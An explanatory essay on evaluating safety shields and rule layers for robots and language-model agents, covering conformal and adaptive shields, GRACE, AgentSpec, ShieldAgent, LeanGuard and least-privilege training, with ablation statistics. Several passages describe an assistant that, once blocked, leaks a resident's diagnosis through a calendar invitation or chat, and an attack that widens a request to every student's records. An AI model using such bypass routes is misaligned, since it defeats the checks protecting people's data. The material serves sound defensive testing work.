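Some shields account for imperfect knowledge while they run. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a train that must stop before a certain point on a track whose slope is unknown. An inference module uses noisy measurements to estimate how much the slope could be speeding up the train. As the estimates improve, the shield lets the train brake later.

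The module is separate from the safety rule, so a tester can disable it and leave the shield with a fixed worst-case value. The shield then assumes the steepest slope possible anywhere on the line. At speed *v*, with a guaranteed braking rate *b*, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2b).

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s² on level track. The steepest slope would reduce this braking rate by 0.5 m/s², so with the module off the shield allows 20² / (2 × 0.5) = 400 metres for stopping. With the module on, the shield uses an upper limit of 0.1 m/s² for the reduction at the train's current position. If the reduction can grow by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre, it can't exceed 0.3 m/s² within the next 400 metres. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.7 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to about 286 metres.

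Disabling the module should make the train slower but no less safe. If the train overruns the stopping point more often with the module on, either the module's estimates are wrong or one of the assumptions behind them is false. This ablation tests a learned input directly, whereas removing the safety rule would not. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and depends on a correct model of the train, a known level of measurement noise and a known limit on how quickly the slope changes. The shield also assumes the train's reported position and speed are correct, so the proof doesn't cover camera errors in locating the train.

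*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) deals with errors in perception. Its extractor returns a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. A care robot with such a shield would stay out of a bathroom if its extractor returned "occupied or empty".

The sets come from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The developer first runs the network on calibration images with known answers and records how little probability it sometimes gives to the right one. From these results, the developer sets a threshold that would include the right answer in about 95% of cases. In use, the extractor reports every answer that meets the threshold. In general,

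P(the true state is in the reported set) ≥ 1 − α,

where *α* is the error rate the developer chooses, here 5%.

This guarantee requires the calibration images and later images to be *exchangeable*, roughly meaning that they come from the same mix of situations. A shield can break this condition by changing where the agent goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield on and repeating the process, but leave this for future work. They have not yet proved that the actions their shield permits are safe when perception is imperfect, either for a single step or for a whole run.

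Even if the condition holds, the 95% is an average. If a tenth of the images come from the night shift, the sets could contain the true state 97% of the time by day and 77% at night. If errors were independent, there would also be a 79% chance that at least one of 30 sets missed the true state, though not every miss leads to an unsafe action.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for a whole run when perception is perfect. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most *λ*, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. With *λ* at 0.1, the strictest setting in their experiments, the upper limit for 30 steps is 96%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that.

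The conformal shield was tested on a simulated robot that used a camera to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway. The network had to identify which of 15 combinations of position and direction the robot was in. Compared with a shield that trusted the network's single answer, the conformal shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced these failures further, but the larger sets of possible states often left no action that was safe in every state, so the robot got stuck. The robot completed more runs with the conformal shield than with the single-answer shield at 95% coverage, but fewer at the two higher levels.

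These probabilities come from a mathematical model of the robot. The model draws each perception error from a table of how often the network confuses one state with another. It doesn't account for errors that persist, such as when the same glare affects 20 frames in a row, so the real risk could be higher.

Conformal prediction also assumes the calibration labels are correct. If a care robot uses it for the label "harmful", a 95% guarantee means the prediction set will usually contain the answer the annotators would have given. The guarantee provides no protection if the annotators were wrong about what is harmful.

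## Testing rule layers around language-model agents

Many newer agents use a large language model as the base policy. Suppose the nursing home also has an office assistant of this kind, which reads emails, looks up records and sends messages. One of its rules is that it may send a resident's medical details only to people on that resident's contact list. The tester still compares the agent with and without its rule layer, but four differences affect how to run the test.

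First, nobody can list all the assistant's possible actions. Pac-Man has at most five moves, but an email can contain anything, so the tester can't add up the probabilities of all the forbidden actions. The tester can estimate the total by generating the model's next step 50 times from the same point in a conversation and counting how many of the results the rules forbid. Most rule layers check only tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "send this text to this address". Ordinary text may go unchecked, so an assistant that is blocked from emailing a diagnosis might still type it into a chat window.

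The model's output also varies between runs. Matching random seeds helps less than it does in a game, because once two runs differ by a word, the same random numbers apply to different choices.

Third, the agent replans after a block. Pac-Man takes his next-best move, but a language model receives the refusal as input and generates a different response. The assistant might ask a nurse, remove the diagnosis, give up, or put the diagnosis in a calendar invitation that no rule covers.

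Finally, a language model often also extracts the facts that the rules use, for instance by deciding whether an email contains "medical details". These facts can be wrong, and they can change from run to run. To check for changes, the tester can save one proposed email and run it through the rule layer 20 times. If the verdict changes, the inconsistency is in the layer, not the agent.

### Repeated samples

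With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the variance of the measured violation rate is

(B + W/k) / n,

where *B* is the variance of the true rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 20% of runs, and the rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. *B* is then 0.04 and *W* is 0.12. Running 50 tasks once each gives a standard error of 5.7 points, and running them eight times each reduces it to 3.3. Running 400 different tasks once each takes the same 400 runs and gives a standard error of 2.0.

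Running new tasks improves the estimate of the overall failure rate more than repeating old ones does. But only repeated runs can show whether a 20% failure rate means that one task in five always fails or that every task fails occasionally. If certain tasks always fail, that suggests a gap in the rules for those tasks.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) ran 276 ordinary tasks four times each and 224 safety-heavy tasks eight times each. This is a sensible use of computing time, but the safety-heavy tasks make up 45% of the tasks and 62% of the runs, so a pooled rate gives them extra weight. Averaging the per-task rates avoids this.

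### The first block and the final outcome

Because the agent replans, the tester needs to score both the first block and the state of the world when the run ends. Suppose the layer blocks an email in 40 of 200 runs. In 22 of these, the assistant then sends a version without medical details. In ten it gives up, and in eight it sends the details by a route that the rules don't cover. The log records 40 successful blocks, but the layer protected the resident in only 32 of those runs, and the assistant did its job in 22. As with the robot, the tester needs evidence from outside the layer, in this case from the mailbox and the calendar.

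In log-only mode, the model never receives a refusal, so the first forbidden call in each run is the safest one to compare. To see the effect of a block, the tester can copy the conversation at that point, which is easier than restoring a robot's state. Twenty copies continue after a refusal, and another 20 continue in a sandbox where the email goes through.

*LeanGuard* (2026) checks tool calls against rules written in the proof language Lean. In a kind of log-only test, the researchers recorded agents working without the guard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and then checked the recorded calls against the rules. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something, in 28 runs. When turned on, the guard stopped 1,702 calls across two versions of the test, or about 850 per version.

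The guard therefore stopped about 26 calls for every harmful one found without it. The two counts measure different things, because the 33 harmful calls exclude forbidden calls that failed or changed nothing, and an agent that receives a refusal may try again and be stopped again.

The wording of the refusal may matter as well. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, and 68.9% when it only refused. Only the last figure is significantly lower than the first. This doesn't establish that explanations help, because *LeanGuard* compares each version of the guard with the unguarded agents, not with the other version. The guard's effect also varies by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5.

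### GRACE

In some designs, the rules influence the agent before it makes a proposal. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide an agent into three modules. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", and it develops the reason theories of the bridge robot. The modules run in this order:

Φ = M(o)

p = D(Φ, o)

a = G(p, Φ, o)

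The Moral Module *M* reads the observation *o*, applies its rules and produces Φ, a list of permitted *types* of action, such as "report a risk of harm". The Decision-Making Module *D*, which contains the original agent, receives the list and proposes a specific action *p*, such as calling a certain phone number. The Guard *G* checks whether *p* fits a permitted type. If it does, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the Guard blocks it and can request another proposal.

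Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant whose two initial rules are to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The Moral Module treats the patient's location as private and permits only actions that protect it. The assistant can't usefully call for help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The Guard approves because this reveals no private data.

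A Moral Advisor, who has the same role as the bridge robot's moral judge, then objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the rule on private data.

Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with respecting the patient's wish, and neither rule has priority. The Moral Module permits either action, and the Decision-Making Module selects one. If it selects reporting but proposes calling a number that isn't an emergency number, the Guard can block the call.

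### Separating the two routes

The Decision-Making Module and the Guard both receive the list of permitted types, so the rules can affect a decision by informing the choice or by blocking it. If the Guard never blocks anything, the module may have proposed only permitted types because it had the list. Counting altered decisions would not capture this effect, because the proposals already reflect the rules.

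Four sets of runs separate the routes, one for each combination of two settings. The tester either gives the Decision-Making Module the list or withholds it, and sets the Guard either to enforce or only to log. When withholding the list, the tester should replace it with neutral text of similar length, because a shorter prompt could itself change the model's behaviour. The tester should also switch off the Moral Advisor so that the rules stay the same.

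Suppose the tester writes 50 variations of the first patient's message and runs each 20 times per setting, with the third rule in place. The right outcome is a report to an emergency service. The numbers are invented.

| List given to the Decision-Making Module | Guard | First proposal forbidden | No report by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Log-only | 400 | 380 |
| Yes | Log-only | 50 | 45 |
| No | Enforcing | 400 | 60 |
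| Yes | Enforcing | 50 | 10 |

With both routes on, the rules prevent 370 failures in 1,000 runs. The list alone prevents 335 and the Guard alone prevents 320. These add up to far more than 370 because either route could have prevented most of the failures without the other. Because of this overlap, testing only the Guard while the list is on makes the rules seem to do little. The Guard blocks the first proposal in only 5% of runs, and setting it to log-only adds just 35 failures.

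The number of forbidden first proposals shouldn't depend on the Guard, which acts only after the first proposal. If runs with and without the Guard differ in this number by more than chance would explain, they must also differ in some other way.

The first row also shows whether the model would have complied without the rules. If it would have, a Guard that never blocks shows nothing about either route. The Guard may also never block because it fails to recognise violations, so the tester should send it a few bad proposals directly, such as a call to the wrong number.

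If the Guard's refusal mentions the permitted types, it also gives the Decision-Making Module the rules, which can blur the difference between the routes. A refusal without an explanation keeps them separate. Jahn and colleagues also allow the Moral Module to send its reasons with the list, and further runs could show whether the reasons have any additional effect.

The message asking the assistant not to intervene needs a separate test. Both types of action are permitted, so some runs will probably end in a report and others won't. This variation comes from the Decision-Making Module, and the Guard should accept either choice.

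A third kind of message tests the Guard's definition. Jahn and colleagues let an action pass if it fits *some* permitted type, which works when the permitted types conflict. But suppose a patient mentions a home address and asks not to talk about family. The data rule and the wish rule both apply, and the assistant can easily obey both. Read literally, the definition still allows a reply that avoids the topic of family but gives the address to a stranger, because that reply fits one permitted type.

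### Finding the faulty module

The records can also help locate a fault. Jahn and colleagues distinguish two causes of an objection from the Moral Advisor. Either the Moral Module produced the wrong list of actions, or the Decision-Making Module proposed an action that wasn't on the list and the Guard failed to stop it. The Moral Module can determine which, because it has the list it sent. In the first therapy case, reporting the risk wasn't on the list, so the fault was in the Moral Module.

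The tester also has to check whether the action taken matched anything on the list, because checking only for the right action can lead the tester to blame the wrong module. Suppose the second patient asks the assistant not to intervene, the assistant complies, and the Moral Advisor objects. Reporting the risk and following the patient's wish were both on the list, so the other modules worked as intended. The fault is in the Moral Module, which lacks a priority between the two rules.

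The extracted facts in the log can show another cause. If a patient writes "you won't hear from me after tonight", the module may not recognise a risk of harm. The list would then be wrong even though the norm base contains the right rule, so adding the rule again wouldn't help.

Jahn and colleagues present the therapy cases as illustrations and leave evaluation to later work. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well the system learns from human overseers. They also cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, rbama for reinforcement learning and guardiance for language models. They say these programs show that the approach is feasible, but they report no ablation of either, so how much each route contributes in GRACE is still unknown.

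### Trigger counts in AgentSpec

Published results are available for simpler designs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that constrain an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, run a fixed action, or tell the model about the violation and ask it to replan. A rule that asks the user can fire without changing what the agent does, because the user may approve the action, so the tester needs to record the user's answer as well as whether the rule fired.

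Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules fired on 333 of these. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. The rules therefore fired on 79% of the attempts and stopped 65%.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases. They may have left out two categories in which no rule fired because the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw the researchers had asked for. Without these categories, the rules fired on 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, but those 333 include 58 programs that still went ahead.

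All 58 come from four categories. The researchers let through every flagged program in those four and none in the other 18 categories where rules fired. They may have been judging the type of program more than each individual program, so the 333 verdicts probably contain less information than 333 independent judgments would. In another category, deleting sensitive files, the agent refused all 30 instructions, so the test provides no evidence about that rule.

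Wang and colleagues also ran a simulated household robot with and without the rules. Without them, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in each of nine categories, and with them it carried out none. In a tenth category, liquid spills, it carried out none with or without the rules. The robot completed 58.6% of safe tasks without the rules and 54.3% with them.

These rules were handwritten. When the language model OpenAI o1 wrote the robot's rules instead, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards, according to the paper's abstract. One of the paper's tables contradicts the abstract by giving 95.56% as the share of risky scenarios caught.

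### When the guard is partly a language model

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use language models to extract rules from policy documents and to decide which facts hold. A program then checks each rule. The rules have weights, so breaking one doesn't always block an action. If *S₁* is the total weight of the rules satisfied when the agent acts and *S₀* the total when it doesn't, the action passes if

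(e^S₁ − e^S₀) / (e^S₁ + e^S₀) ≥ ε,

where the user sets the threshold ε. Suppose a rule against disclosing medical details has weight 2, and a rule that requires disclosure in an emergency has weight 3. In an emergency, disclosure satisfies only the second rule and silence satisfies only the first. The result is 0.46, so with a threshold of zero the assistant may disclose the details. The log will then contain a broken rule next to an approved action, although nothing has malfunctioned.

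On recorded runs, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules the agent had broken. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked for a verdict, it judged about three quarters of the runs correctly but identified only 31.5% of the broken rules. A guard can therefore reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so testers have to score its verdicts separately from the rules it identifies as broken.

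Chen and colleagues then used ShieldAgent to give feedback to a web agent as it worked on six websites. On average, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 45% to 64%. The 64% is well below the 90.1% for recorded runs, but the second test involves different tasks and depends on how the agent responds to feedback.

The rise in compliance is hard to interpret because the rate is calculated only from completed tasks. Suppose the agent completes 60 tasks and complies with the policy in 27 of them, or 45%. If the guard makes it fail 17 of the tasks in which it broke the policy, it complies in 27 of the remaining 43, or 63%. Compliance has risen by about as much as in the experiment, but the agent still completes only 27 tasks within the policy. Reporting compliant completions as a share of all tasks avoids this problem.

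When a guard has several parts, the rules may contribute little to its protection. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, discussed below, covers requirements that rules can enforce directly, but many attacks break no such requirement. *MAS-Guard* (2026) combines protections for each agent with fixed checks on the format and routing of messages and further checks on their meaning. The fixed checks alone reduced the success rate of attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%, which is within the margin of error. In one example, a request to prepare a quiz for one student became a request for every student's records. The expanded request passed the fixed checks, but a check on its meaning stopped it. Switching off the whole guard at once would not have separated the effect of the fixed checks from that of the other parts.

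Fixed rules do much better when they cover the violations being counted. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that agents without guardrails broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of runs. Symbolic guardrails prevented all such violations without making the agents less useful. The guardrails block exactly what the test counts, so the absence of violations follows from the design. Violations also fell on a benchmark scored partly by a separate language model, which is more informative.

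A symbolic component can also correct a model's moral judgements. Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, and Jahn and colleagues note that it has systematic biases. A hybrid version splits a question, such as whether to shoot a bear to save your child, into parts. It collects judgements on the parts from Delphi and from ten general moral principles, and a solver then looks for the judgements that conflict with the rest. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on adversarial questions and 2.0% lower on ordinary ones.

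This comparison adds the splitting, the principles and the solver at once, so it doesn't show what the principles contribute. The solver also checks only for consistency, so it can't correct a bias that all the judgements share.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Many developers write the rules into the model's instructions. This leaves no log of which rules fired, and the only way to ablate the rules is to delete the text. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports such an ablation in situations designed to provoke violations. Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 98.5% of runs without the policy text and 14.8% with it.

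Tu and Tu got a very different result. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use no more access than a task requires. For example, an agent that only has to suggest a fix for a bug shouldn't edit the file. "Safe success" means completing the task, with evidence, without exceeding the necessary access. They count attempts to exceed it even if a separate program blocks them, so the measure reflects the model's own behavior.

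The training prompt included reminders to use as little access as possible. Tu and Tu tested the finished model with the full training prompt, with the same prompt minus the reminders, and with a one-line prompt. They ran 206 tasks eight times each.

| Prompt | Safe success, untrained model | Safe success, trained model | Excess access, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
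| Without the reminders | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

Deleting the reminders left the trained model's safe success unchanged, from which Tu and Tu conclude that the model has internalised the behaviour. This is plausible, but the untrained model hardly changed either, so the reminders had little effect even before training. The trained model does much better than the untrained one with the same prompt, which is stronger evidence of internalisation.

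The last column counts runs in which the model completed the task but used too much access. Their number rose from 12 to 16 without the reminders, which could easily be chance, and to 24 with the one-line prompt. That prompt also left out instructions for using the tools, so the second increase may have nothing to do with the rule.

Tu and Tu trained three models and tested the wording on the best one, which they had chosen using the same 206 tasks. The other two had safe success rates of only about 86% on those tasks. Whether the weaker models depend more on the reminders is unknown.

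The trained model's restraint also transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks. ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark, tests whether an agent switches to a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. With the standard prompt, the untrained model made this unnecessary switch in 45.2% of cases and the trained model in 45.0%. Adding instructions about access reduced the rates to 41.2% and 37.9%, respectively. These instructions made almost no difference on tasks like those in training, but on new tasks the trained model needed them to do better than the untrained one.
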